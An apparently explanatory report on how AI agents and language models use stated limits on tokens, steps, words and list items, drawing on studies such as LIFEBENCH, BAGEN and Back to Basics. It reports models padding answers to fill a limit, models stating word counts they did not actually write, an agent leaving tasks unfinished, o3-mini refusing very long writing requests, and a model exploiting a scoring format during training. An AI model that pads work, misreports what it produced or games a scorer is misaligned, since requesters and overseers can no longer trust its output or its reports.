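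Differences between models were much more consistent. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on problems they all solved and on problems they all failed. There is better evidence for lowering a bill by switching models than by giving a model a token budget.

### Whether agents can fill what they cannot count

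Nabi and colleagues suggest that stating the budget may have made no difference because agents cannot estimate their token use reliably, and they cite the findings of Bai and colleagues as evidence. An agent can count rounds of work exactly, so it might be able to use a limit on rounds. The same reasoning would explain why an agent doesn't expand its work to fill a token budget, since it can't aim to use all its tokens if it can't tell how many it has used.

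The experiments on action limits partly support this. When Zhang and colleagues stated a limit in actions and showed a running count, Qwen2.5-7B made many more searches than it did without either, and Qwen3-32B made more searches when the stated limit was larger. But those agents were answering questions with a broken search tool, while the agents with token budgets were repairing code, and a test could show when they had finished. Either difference might explain why the two groups behaved differently.

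The countdown experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. Nabi and colleagues and Ramp each had the harness keep count and show the agent the result, and neither saw a meaningful change. An agent may be unable to use even a correct balance, because it also needs to predict how much of the budget its next action will use. A step limit doesn't require this prediction, because each step always uses one. *BAGEN* (2026), a test of budget awareness, examines this kind of prediction by asking agents to estimate whether they can finish within the remaining budget. Its tasks include coding under a token budget and running a warehouse with limits on money, time and stock.

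*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to run errands in simulated apps by writing Python code. Some agents had a budget in tokens, some in steps and some in API calls, which are requests from the agent's code to an app. The prompt always stated the total budget, and the harness reported how much was left after each turn.

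When training had rewarded only success, the 9-billion-parameter agent used about the same number of tokens, steps and API calls whatever the stated budget. When training had also penalized overspending, its use of tokens and steps generally rose with the budget, most clearly on hard tasks. Its use of API calls depended on how hard the task was and changed comparatively little with the budget. These results don't fit the idea that agents respond only to budgets they can count, because agents can count API calls as easily as steps but can't count tokens.

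So the agents did not always respond to a limit on a resource they could easily count. They did respond to limits on resources that were hard to count once they had a reason to watch the balance. Agents used more when they had a larger budget, but this wasn't clearly waste, because those that spent more generally completed more tasks. The evidence is limited because Lamb and colleagues tested small models from one family, mostly with a single training run for each method, and their prompts gave the count along with advice on saving the resource.

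Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes what the company noticed when it put that model into Devin, its coding agent. The model behaved as if it knew how much room was left in its context window, the most text it can take into account at once. When it estimated that the window was nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low.

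Cognition had some success with reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It also worked well to enable a million-token context window but let the agent use only 200,000 tokens, and the agent then stopped rushing. Cognition's account describes product development without measurements, and the limit was a technical one, not a budget set by a user. Still, it suggests that the size of a token limit can change how a coding agent works, even when the agent misjudges how close it is to the limit. In this case, the agent stopped too early.

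Anthropic's task budgets include a countdown, so newer Claude models no longer have to guess how many tokens they have left. The guide describes the budget as both a "soft hint" and "a target to pace against", which could lead an agent to behave in different ways when a job turns out to be easy. The smallest budget the service accepts is 20,000 tokens, far more than an agent could sensibly use on a task like creating Microsoft's one-word file, which needs about 50 output tokens.

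Nabi and colleagues propose repeating their experiment with a limit on rounds instead of tokens. To test whether an agent fills its budget, researchers would also have to let it continue after it succeeds and state several different budgets without enforcing them. Giving the same agent the same tasks with equivalent budgets in steps and in tokens would then show whether the unit affects its behavior.

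## Writing to a word limit or a maximum number of items

A word limit restricts the answer itself, while limits on steps and tokens restrict the work behind it, most of which the requester never sees. A reader can therefore recognize padding more easily than a needless search, by removing a sentence and checking whether anything is missing. Padding tends to consist of repetition, conclusions that restate the answer, caveats that would suit almost any subject, and extra items that are weaker than the earlier ones.

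### A short answer made longer

Suppose a manager asks why the company's online shop went down and allows up to 150 words. This invented answer takes 60:

> The shop was down from 09:10 to 09:52 on Tuesday because its security certificate had expired. Automatic renewal failed, and the warning emails went to an employee who has left. Engineers installed a new certificate by hand. They have redirected the warnings to the team and will test the renewal on Friday.

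An agent that took 150 words as the expected length might add the following sentences.

| Addition | Words | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| "Here is a summary of what caused Tuesday's problem with the shop." | 12 | Nothing. The manager knows what the question was. |
| "Security certificates let a browser confirm that a website is genuine, and browsers warn visitors away when one expires." | 19 | Useful background, if the manager doesn't know what a certificate is. |
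| "In other words, the shop went down because nobody renewed the certificate in time." | 14 | Repeats the cause, less accurately. |
| "It is worth noting that outages can have several causes, and further investigation may reveal other factors." | 17 | A caveat that would fit any outage. |
| "The team could also consider reviewing its other systems for similar problems." | 12 | A weak extra suggestion that names no system and no problem. |
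| "Overall, the new certificate and redirected warnings should help prevent this happening again." | 13 | Restates the end of the answer. |

The answer now has 147 words, and its fill ratio has risen from 0.40 to 0.98. Both versions report the same seven facts about the outage, so the average has risen from about 9 words per fact to 21. For a manager who needed the explanation of certificates, 79 words would be enough, which is little more than half the limit.

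Two of the additions do some harm. "Nobody renewed the certificate" suggests that a person forgot, but an automatic process failed. The caveat casts doubt on a cause that the engineers have already established, so the manager may ask them to keep looking.

### Checks that look only for overruns

A program that checks a 150-word limit by counting words would pass both versions but reject one with 151 words, even if the last word was useful.

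*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that makes small edits to a prompt to see which ones change a model's behaviour. In one task, the aim was to find edits that shorten answers to questions such as how to cook an omelette, and the checker recorded only whether an answer had fewer than 50 words. That suited the task, but an answer that needed 15 words and took 49 would also count as a success.

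One of the scores in *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of word limits discussed here, has the same blind spot. *LIFEBENCH* gave 26 models 360 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, which included answering open questions, summarizing long documents, reasoning about a problem and continuing a story. Each task was set at ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and the text had to be "equal to", "at most" or "at least" each length, which makes 10,800 requests.

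Each answer gets a score out of 100 that depends on its deviation from the limit:

*d* = (words written − limit) / limit

Under "equal to", an answer that is too short scores 100 × e^(5*d*) and one that is too long scores 100 × e^(−2*d*). Under "at most", overlong answers lose points in the same way, but every answer below the limit scores 100. Applied to the answers about the shop, with a further version that overruns, the formulas give these scores:

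| Length of answer | "At most 150 words" | "Equal to 150 words" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 100 | 5.0 |
| 147 words | 100 | 90.5 |
| 165 words | 81.9 | 81.9 |

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose the "at most" rule because any answer under a ceiling complies with it equally well. The rule measures compliance correctly, but it gives a concise answer and a padded one the same score. The "equal to" rule scores the padded answer higher, so it would be the wrong measure for a requester who meant a ceiling.

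The difference between the two scores also makes the headline results easy to misread as evidence that models understand ceilings much better than exact targets. Under "at most", 19 of the 26 models averaged more than 90 points, while under "equal to", 23 averaged less than 60. But a model that ignored the wording and always wrote 40 per cent of the stated number would score 100 under "at most" and 5 under "equal to".

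### What models wrote under "at most"

The lengths are more informative than the scores. For limits up to 8,192 words, the detailed results under "at most" count every shortfall as zero, so fill ratios can't be calculated from them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reported the shortfalls in full in a further test with limits of 16,384 and 32,768 words. The average lengths below are calculated from those figures and are approximate because the published percentages are whole numbers. Each Chinese character counts as a word.

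| Model | "Equal to 16,384" | "At most 16,384" | "At most 32,768" | Fill ratios under "at most" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 10,980 | 1,970 | 1,970 | 0.12 and 0.06 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 6,880 | 4,590 | 4,260 | 0.28 and 0.13 |
| LongWriter-GLM4-9B | 7,860 | 5,240 | 5,240 | 0.32 and 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2,130 | 660 | 660 | 0.04 and 0.02 |
| o3-mini | 330 | 1,150 | 980 | 0.07 and 0.03 |

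Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote more than five times as much when the number was a target as when it was a ceiling, so it responded to the wording. Doubling the ceiling made no visible difference to the average length of its output, meaning its limit elasticity was close to zero. LongWriter-GLM4-9B, a model trained to produce long texts, wrote far more under a ceiling than Gemini-2.5-Pro did, but its output didn't get longer as the ceiling rose either.

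The extended test covered 11 models at both ceilings. Doubling the ceiling changed average length by less than 15 per cent for ten of them, and rounding could explain much of that. The eleventh, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from an average of about 1,150 words to 1,640, possibly because some open models occasionally repeated themselves until they reached their maximum output.

The result for o3-mini was the opposite. It wrote less when asked for 16,384 words than when given that number as a maximum. It often refused requests for very long texts, but a maximum gave it no reason to refuse, since it could comply by writing a shorter text.

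These figures are good evidence that models don't drift towards just any number in the prompt, but weaker evidence about ordinary limits. Few of these models could write 16,384 words on request, so they were unlikely to aim for that number, whereas any of them could easily stretch a 60-word answer to 147.

The tasks would also make filling hard to detect at lower limits. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote nearly 2,000 words on average when the ceiling was far above that. Under a ceiling of 512, it would therefore have to shorten most of its answers, so an average close to 512 would not be a sign of padding. Filling would be most obvious on factual and yes-or-no questions, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues left these out because such questions can't support long answers. The experiment also stated a number in every condition, so there is no natural length to compare with.

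### When the number is the request

A model that closely matches a stated number is behaving correctly if the user wanted that number. *BELLMAN* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Microsoft that depends on this behavior. When a service has too many requests, the system prompts the model for shorter answers so that the servers can keep up.

The researchers first tested whether models would follow a requested length. Each model summarized 100 research papers "in N words", with N running from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 50, and wrote ten summaries of every paper at each length. The typical length rose with N. Larger models generally kept closer to N than smaller models of the same family, and GPT-4o kept closest. The researchers tried three wordings with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, and "exactly N words" gave the best match.

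The phrase "in N words" sets a target length, so these results don't show that models treat maximums as targets, although a chart of them would look exactly like one of models writing up to a maximum.

However, the system's purpose calls for something closer to a maximum length, since an overloaded service gains nothing from extra words. The controller predicts how long the summary would normally be, subtracts between 5 and 20 per cent, and requests exactly that number of words. Its predictions were off by 36 words on average. If a summary would normally have 400 words but the controller predicts 436, a 5 per cent reduction leads it to request exactly 414. A model that follows the instruction then writes 14 more words than it would have without it. Requesting at most 414 would avoid this, but the lengths would be less predictable.

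LIFEBench gives a rough measure of how much a model will lengthen its text to meet a required word count. GPT-4o averaged about 980 words when told to write exactly 1,024, and about 660 when told to write at most 16,384. It therefore wrote roughly 50% more when given an exact length than when given a much larger maximum. However, it wrote only about 1,150 words when asked for exactly 8,192.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also examined the intermediate reasoning of Claude-3.7-Sonnet-Thinking while it was trying to expand a five-sentence story about a trip to the beach to 1,024 words. The model drafted the story, counted the words, trimmed it, and then added what it counted as 108 words to reach the target. It calculated the total as exactly 1,024 words, but the story it delivered had 1,088. The reasoning took 5,910 words. Even a 16-word story took 466 words of drafting and counting.

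Most models estimated their own length less accurately than this one. When asked for their word counts, they gave figures closer to the number requested than to the number they had written. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its text was far from that length. A word count that a model gives at the end of an answer is therefore no evidence that the answer kept to its limit.

Occasionally a model objected to the required length. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, asked to summarize a Chinese government briefing in 8,192 characters, replied that this was far beyond a reasonable length and that a summary should be concise, not expanded to an arbitrary size. It then began a summary anyway. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues count such replies as a "lazy strategy". The model failed to follow the instruction, but its reason was good, since the source texts for the summaries had only 10,000 to 15,000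 words or characters.

They also used GPT-4o to grade the English answers written under the "equal to" condition, to test whether long targets led to worse writing. For the largest group of models, quality peaked at around 512 or 1,024 words and then fell by less than one point out of ten. This suggests that most models did not reach their targets by gross repetition, although several open models produced meaningless repetition when they ran past 8,192 words. Milder padding could easily have gone unnoticed, because the grader rewarded breadth and depth, was instructed to disregard length, and did not assess whether half the text would have been enough. Model graders may also favour long answers in general.

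### Ranges and hard stops in later tests

The LIFEBench models date from early 2025 or before. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which seven models that can process images wrote aesthetic critiques. Human critiques averaged 54 words. The models' averages ranged from 240 to 397 words when the prompt gave no length. They fell to between 47.6 and 117.7 words when the prompt gave a range of 30 to 60, and to between 37.1 and 96.6 when it gave a range of 20 to 45.

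Stating a length therefore made these models write much less. In both cases, even the briefest model averaged more than the middle of the range. This is probably because a model that would otherwise write at least 240 words shortens its answer only until it complies, so the averages don't necessarily show a preference for the upper limit. The range also has a lower end, so the experiment doesn't test how models respond to a maximum alone.

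The same experiment shows that a hard cap on length, like an enforced limit on steps, can make a model appear to be filling its allowance. The researchers capped every critique in these two conditions at 200 tokens, or about 175 to 190 words for these models. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B broke off mid-sentence in 92.1 per cent of its critiques.

*CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, has a more extreme case. Models had a target of 15 tokens and a hard stop at 20. Over 91,720 answers, they averaged 19.8 tokens, and 99.0 per cent of the answers exceeded the target. An average this close to the stop most likely means that the program cut nearly all the answers short. A simple way to distinguish answers that were cut off from answers written to fill the limit is to check whether they end with a complete sentence.

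### A maximum number of items

Requests often limit the number of items rather than words, as in "ask me up to five questions" or, for a code review, "report at most ten findings". Agents can count items more easily than words, so an agent that treats the limit as a target can hit it exactly.

Suppose that a tester plants three faults in an otherwise sound program and asks an agent to review it three times, with a different maximum each time. An agent that fills its limit might produce results like these, which are invented:

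| Maximum | Findings reported | Planted faults found | Other findings | Time spent on other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 30 minutes |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 14 | 70 minutes |

The last column assumes that a developer needs five minutes to check each finding. The elasticity between limits of 5 and 20 is 0.88, and the agent found no more of the planted faults at the higher limits. In a real program, the tester would have to check the other findings before calling them padding, because some might be genuine faults that nobody planted.

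A weak finding in a code review takes more of a developer's time than a weak sentence. The developer can skim past a generic caveat, but has to look at the code before dismissing a reported fault. After six false alarms, the developer may dismiss the seventh finding without looking, even if it is the most serious fault in the program.

An agent can also lengthen a list by splitting one problem into several entries. If a function fails to check for empty input, the agent might report the missing check, the crash it causes and the lack of a test for that case. All three findings are true, but one small change would fix most of the problem. The number of separate changes a list calls for is a better measure of its size than the number of entries.

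When the limit is too low for the job, an agent can instead pack too much into each item. An agent that has found 14 faults but may report only ten could leave out the four least important, as the requester presumably intended. It could also put two faults in some entries, which stays within the limit but makes the list harder to use. A checker that only counts entries would pass this list, as well as a list that splits one fault into three entries or a list of ten trivial complaints.

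An agent should ask a question only if different answers would lead it to do different things. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon and allows up to five questions. The agent needs the dates and the price range. If it also asks about the purpose of the trip, whether the user has visited before and how they heard about the city, the user has to answer three questions that won't affect the booking. The purpose of the trip might be worth asking about if a business traveller would need a desk, but the agent should then be able to give that reason.

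## Why agents fill limits and how training changes it

An agent might split three faults into ten findings because the request allowed ten, or it might search until the harness stops it. Both behaviors use the whole limit, but they probably have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, rewording a request can only help if the agent is responding to the wording. There are six plausible causes, and more than one may affect the same agent. One of them, the loss of any unused budget, would affect few agents.

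### The number becomes a goal

An agent told it may make at most 20 searches might plan to use all 20, then stick to the plan after the fourth search has answered the question. Psychologists have looked for similar behaviour in people.

Elliot Aronson and Harold Gerard published an early experiment in 1966. According to Time magazine's account, Aronson gave one group of students five minutes to prepare a talk about smoking and another group 15 minutes. Both groups then did a similar task with no time limit. The first group again took about five minutes, while the second took eight on average. The students' times still followed the old limits, with an elasticity of about 0.43. The students seem to have learned from the first limit how much preparation a talk needs.

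In *Parkinson's Law as a Goal-Setting Phenomenon* (Bryan and Locke, 1967), people who had more time than a task needed took longer over it than people who had just enough. Bryan and Locke argued that this was an effect of goal-setting, with people choosing a pace to suit the time available. An agent can't use up a search limit by working more slowly, but it can plan more searches.

Brannon, Hershberger and Brock wrote in *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law* (1999) that every earlier demonstration of the law in individuals had some flaw in its method. In their own experiments, students expected to judge four sets of photographs of faces. Those who learned just before the third set that the fourth was cancelled spent longer on the third than the other students did. Two exact repeats gave the same result, as did a version with unpleasant phrases in place of faces. The cancellation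 gave these students spare time, which an agent doesn't experience, rather than a new limit to aim for.

A more recent experiment found that work expanded little, if at all, to fill the time allowed. In *More time, more work*, Goswami and Urminsky (2020) paid 116 people $3 each to solve a jigsaw puzzle on a computer, with a 5-minute limit, a 15-minute limit or no limit. They told participants they could leave or go on to another study as soon as they finished.

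| Limit | Average time taken | Time that other people predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.24 minutes | 3.49 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 2.75 minutes | 6.89 minutes |
| None | 2.23 minutes | Not compared |

The differences in time taken were small enough to be due to chance. The limit may have mattered more in Aronson's experiment because a talk can always be improved, unlike a jigsaw, which has an obvious end. If agents behave similarly, they should fill limits more often on open research questions than on repairs that a test can confirm. The freedom to leave may also have mattered, since a person who has to stay in the room for 15 minutes gains nothing by finishing in three.

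The predictions in the last column come from a second group of people, who earned more the closer they came to the true average. They knew the limits had been assigned at random but still expected the puzzle to take about twice as long under the longer one. Goswami and Urminsky attribute this to habit. Bigger jobs usually have longer deadlines, so a long deadline makes a job seem bigger, even when it carries no information about the job's size.

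A language model could make the same mistake, and it would then do too much work without treating the number as a goal. To test for this, a tester could give the agent a limit of 20 searches in some runs and 80 in others, tell it the limit was drawn at random, and ask it before it starts how many searches the job will need. If the estimates rise with the limit, the agent is misjudging the size of the job. If they stay the same but the agent still makes more searches under the higher limit, it is more likely to be treating the number as a goal.

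The evidence from agents is mixed. In the failing-search experiment, Qwen3-32B made 46 per cent more calls when its stated limit doubled, but stating a token budget had no clear effect on coding agents. If an agent uses just as much when the harness enforces the same limit without stating it, then stating the limit is not the cause of that agent's usage.

### Budgets that expire

US federal agencies generally lose money that they haven't committed by the end of the financial year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that the agencies' spending on purchases in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Information technology projects bought at the end of the year also received lower quality ratings.

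This spending looks like filling, but it happens because the department loses any money it doesn't spend. An official can understand that the budget is a ceiling and still prefer a mediocre computer system to nothing.

An agent that answers the question about the bridge after four searches also leaves 16 unused, but it has no later task to use them on. It would lose something by stopping early if it worked for months on a daily allowance that expired at midnight, or if its operator cut each day's allowance to match the previous day's use. To test whether the agent uses its full allowance to avoid this loss, the operator could let unused amounts carry over. If the agent still used everything by the end of the day, forfeiture would not be the reason.

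### Success earns a reward and effort costs nothing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more likely. If the score is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an agent that finds the date of the bridge in 4 searches gets the same score as one that takes 20.

Such a score can even favour the longer search. Suppose an agent is right 90 per cent of the time after 4 searches and 91 per cent of the time after 20. Searching 20 times raises the average score by 0.01 per question, so training will tend to strengthen the habit, although one percentage point is a small gain for 16 extra searches. A penalty of 0.001 per search would reverse the preference, because the extra searches would then lower the score by 0.016.

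This explains overworking better than it explains why an agent's usage would track a stated limit. But the same kind of training could teach an agent to match its usage to the limit if the limit varied between training tasks. If training doesn't penalize calls and each call has a small chance of helping, the best policy is to use every call allowed, whether the limit is 20 or 80. An agent trained this way might learn to treat the limit as the amount of work the task requires.

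The errand-running agents that Lamb and colleagues trained are evidence against this. Rewarding only success did not make the larger agent's use rise with its stated budget, so in that experiment the lack of a penalty for effort was not enough to make an agent expand its work.

A stricter test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks but give only one a small penalty for every call. If both copies then added the same number of unneeded calls when a tester raised the stated limit, the lack of a penalty could not be the cause.

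### Judges that preferred longer answers

Developers also train models on comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. If the longer answer wins more often than its quality justifies, training produces longer answers, which take up more of any word limit.

The best-known measurements of this preference are a few years old. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained models with a score that rewarded only length, and this reproduced most of the improvement they had obtained with a score learned from people's preferences. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) used a version of GPT-4 as the judge and found that asking a model to be concise or wordy moved its win rate between about 23 and 64 per cent. Adjusting statistically for length narrowed the range to about 42 to 52 per cent.

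These results show how a model could have learned to pad its answers without anyone intending it. They can't show how strongly the judges used in 2026 prefer longer answers, because developers have known about that preference long enough to correct for it.

A judge's general preference for length should make answers longer whether or not the request mentions a number. It would explain why models given no length wrote much longer critiques than people did, but not why an answer grows when the maximum rises from 200 words to 500. It would also explain little about how many searches an agent runs if the judge sees only the finished answer. A judge that sees the whole log might reward an agent for looking thorough, but that claim needs separate evidence.

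A tester can check whether a general tendency to write long answers explains why an agent fills a limit by asking for the same answer with no length stated. If the agent writes 150 words without a limit and 450 when allowed "up to 500", that tendency can't be the whole explanation.

### Texts written to a word count

Language models first learn to predict large amounts of existing text. Some of it consists of assignments with a stated length, followed by essays close to that length because the writers expected to lose marks for a short one. Competition entries, abstracts and newspaper columns follow similar rules. A model might have learned from these that when a request mentions a word count, the text that follows is about that long, however the request is phrased.

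This explanation is conjecture. It is plausible for essays but much less so for tool calls, because few people have published a search limit together with a record of how they used it up. The results from *LIFEBENCH* also count against a simple version, in which models learn only to associate a number with a length. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote far less when the number was a maximum than when it was an exact target.

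Varying the genre of the request is an easy way to test the conjecture. A tester could ask for the same explanation as a school essay and as a note to a colleague, each of up to 500 words. An essay of 480 words and a note of 150 would support the conjecture, although a model might have good reasons to write more in an essay. Equal padding in both would count against the conjecture. A conclusive test would require training two models, one of them without any text written to a stated length, and comparing how they respond to the same maximum.

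### An agent that cannot end its own work

An agent may also use its whole limit because nothing else ends the run. It might not recognize that it has finished, or it might recognize this and keep going, as the small models did when they labeled result after result useless and continued to search. The limit then determines how much the agent does, even if the agent was never told the limit.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that removed the ability to stop. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 imitation websites and used them to train an agent based on Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Most of the training examples were short demonstrations of a single skill, such as setting a price filter with a slider. The model learned to copy the next action at each step of a demonstration, including the "done" action at the end of each one, which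 ends the run.

After this training, the agent completed 80.3 per cent of single-skill tasks on websites it had not seen, up from 55.3 per cent. It tended to stop too soon on longer tasks, so Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained another version on the same examples without the final "done". They gave the agents a budget of 40 actions per task and tested them on 62 tasks from unfamiliar websites in their own collection and on the 154 tasks of WebArena-Lite, an existing test.

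| Agent | Median steps, own websites | Success, own websites | Median steps, WebArena-Lite | Success, WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18 | 38.7% | 40 | 27.1% |
| Trained with "done" | 9 | 39.2% | 8 | 20.3% |
| Trained without "done" | 40 | 34.4% | 40 | 22.5% |

The agent trained without "done" used its whole budget of 40 actions in 96 per cent of runs on both sets of tasks. The harness showed every agent the budget and a step counter, and the difference lay in the training examples. A clearer or politer statement of the limit would therefore be unlikely to help. Anyone who saw only this agent's log would probably miss this and conclude that it treated 40 actions as a target.

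The extra actions did not detectably improve success, as neither difference between the two trained agents was statistically significant (p = 0.42 and 0.44). But the test was small, and judging by those p-values, the results are still compatible with a true gain of seven or eight percentage points from the longer runs. The researchers describe the comparison as exploratory.

The longer-running agent scored lower on the researchers' own websites partly because some tasks asked for information. Agents deliver their answers through the "done" action, which this agent had not been trained to use. It passed 23.8 per cent of those 21 tasks, compared with 34.9 per cent for the agent trained with "done". On the 41 tasks that required no answer, the two agents passed 39.8 and 41.5 per cent respectively, so even on these tasks, taking about 30 more steps in a typical run brought no measurable improvement.

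The experiment used a single budget for these tasks, so it can't show how many actions the agent would have taken if allowed 80. The agent's behaviour gives little reason to think it would have chosen to stop at 40. To rule out this cause for another agent, a tester can leave the limit unstated and check whether the agent reliably stops well before the harness would stop it. Most of the models in Microsoft's one-word file test did far too much work, but they generally ended the task.

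### Learning when the whole task is finished

The agent trained with "done" learned to stop too early. Its training examples ended after one skill, or sometimes two, so it learned to end a run after doing one thing. On live websites, the median length of its runs fell from 80 steps to 9 on one collection of tasks and from 100 to 14 on another. Success on those collections fell from 45.5 to 32.8 per cent and from 17.9 to 8.6 per cent.

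Even with the extra steps restored, the model still lacked the ability to link skills together. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had more success when they divided the work between two copies of the model. An untrained copy acted as planner, looking at the page, giving the trained copy one subtask at a time, and deciding when the whole task was complete. The trained copy could take at most 15 actions on each subtask, which kept the subtasks close to the short jobs it had practised.

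With this arrangement, success rose to 58.1 per cent on the researchers' own websites and 36.4 per cent on WebArena-Lite. The planner could see the task as a whole and had not learned to stop after one skill. It still sometimes misjudged when to finish, reaching its own cap of 25 turns in 40 per cent of the WebArena-Lite runs. The system also made more model calls, averaging 36.0 per run on the researchers' own websites, compared with 13.8 for the trained agent working alone.

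Someone who trains an agent on demonstrations should therefore check where the demonstrations end. Examples that stop as soon as the whole request is satisfied teach the agent to do the same. Examples cut from the middle of longer jobs may teach it to stop halfway, and examples without an ending may teach it never to stop.

### Forecasting the work that remains

An agent that could predict how much work remained would have a better basis for stopping than a fixed number. *BAGEN* tests this by recording a complete run and replaying it up to each turn. At each turn, it asks the model to either predict a range for the remaining resource use or declare the task impossible. The recorded run provides the correct answer.

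On runs that succeed, the score rewards a range that contains the true figure and is also narrow. If the lower and upper ends are *a* and *b* and the true remaining use is *R*, a range that contains *R* scores:

1 − (*b* − *a*)/*R*

The score can't go below zero, and a range that doesn't include *R* scores zero. If 1,000 tokens remain, a forecast of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. Forecasts of 500 to 1,500 and 1,050 to 1,100 both score zero, the first because it is too wide and the second because it excludes 1,000.

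Five large models made forecasts in four settings: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), questions that required searching, software repair and warehouse management. In every combination of model and setting, more forecasts were too low than too high. The models were also slow to recognize failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still considered success possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget.

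Training improved some forecasts much more than others. Training Qwen2.5-7B on worked examples from Sokoban raised its accuracy at judging whether a task could still succeed from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. The next stage used reinforcement learning to improve the ranges it forecast. The share of ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5 per cent before any training to 47 per cent after both stages, when the middle of the range was typically 28 per cent away from the true figure.

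Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed completely. The model either declared every task impossible or produced badly formatted answers that exploited the scoring. Even when training succeeded, models tested on a different task kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score on the original one, so an agent trained to make forecasts about puzzles can't be relied on to make them about research.

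The researchers calculated that, even without training, the large models' forecasts were good enough to save tokens if the harness ended each run at the first forecast that success was impossible.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Share of forecasts during successful runs that wrongly said "impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
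| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

Stopping this way would lower the overall success rate by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. The savings were largest in the warehouse and in software repair, and close to zero on the search questions, where most runs ended before the warning came. In a real system, the forecasts would also use tokens, which would reduce the savings.

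*BAGEN* deals with agents that keep working when they are going to fail, but an agent that fills its limit often keeps working after it has succeeded. Agents in the experiment never have to give a forecast at the end of a run, when the correct answer would be zero.

Such forecasts are also hard to use against filling because they are scored against the amount the agent went on to use, which may be more than the task needed. If an agent finds the date at its fourth search and then makes 16 more, a forecast of "16 searches remaining" after the fourth would count as perfect. To teach an agent to stop, the training would have to compare its forecast with the least further work that would complete the task, which for the question about the bridge is zero after the fourth search.

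### Charging for tool calls

Developers can also lower a model's training score for unnecessary effort. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, trained models to answer questions with a search tool and to solve mathematics problems by running code. A correct answer scored lower if the model had made more tool calls than it needed, and a wrong answer got no credit for using few. They report that tool calls fell by up to about 70 per cent across several tests, while accuracy stayed similar. The models were small by the standards of 2026.

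By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues stated a penalty in the prompt, three small models mostly still waited for the last action. A stated penalty works only if the model considers it when choosing. Training with a penalty changes which choices become habits, so it can work even if the model never calculates the penalty.

How the score penalises searches makes a large difference. Suppose an agent answers a hard question correctly 20 per cent of the time from memory and 45 per cent of the time after six searches. One scoring rule deducts 0.05 for every search, whether or not the answer is right. Another gives a wrong answer zero and reduces the value of a correct answer by 5 per cent of its original value for every search.

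| Question | Agent's choice | Average score with a deduction for every search | Average score when only correct answers lose value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Answer from memory | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hard | Search six times, then answer | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Impossible | Give up at once | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | Search ten times, then give up | −0.50 | 0 |

When every search lowers the score, the agent does better by guessing, so training teaches it to stop too early on hard questions. Six searches are worthwhile if the deduction applies only to correct answers. But this rule doesn't discourage ten searches on an impossible question, because the score is zero either way. To stop an agent from using its whole budget on hopeless tasks, a developer therefore has to deduct for searches in failed attempts too, which brings back the risk of giving up too soon.

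The size of the deduction matters as well. If a correct answer is worth $10 to the requester, a deduction of 0.05 amounts to 50 cents per search, about fifty times the one-cent fee that Anthropic charged in 2025. A deduction matching that fee would be 0.001, and six searches would then earn an average of 0.444 on the hard question, more than twice the score for guessing. A deduction of 0.001 would be too small for a requester who valued the answer at ten cents. An agent trained with a single deduction will therefore search too little for some people and too much for others.

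If a penalty applies only to calls beyond the limit, the agent learns not to go over but has no reason to stop below it.

Average results can hide early stopping. Suppose that nine-tenths of a company's tasks are easy and that an agent's success rate on the rest falls from 60 to 30 per cent after its developer penalises each call. The overall success rate drops by only 3 percentage points, while the number of calls may fall by half, so the change looks worthwhile. The developer would notice the damage by testing the agent separately on tasks that need many calls, with a limit high enough to allow them.

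## Setting a limit that the agent does not fill

Most people who give work to an agent can't retrain it to stop sooner, but they can change the request and often the harness. Suppose a company uses an agent to check whether five suppliers hold valid safety certificates. The request allows "up to 100 tool calls", and the bills are higher than the company expected.

### Deciding what the limit protects

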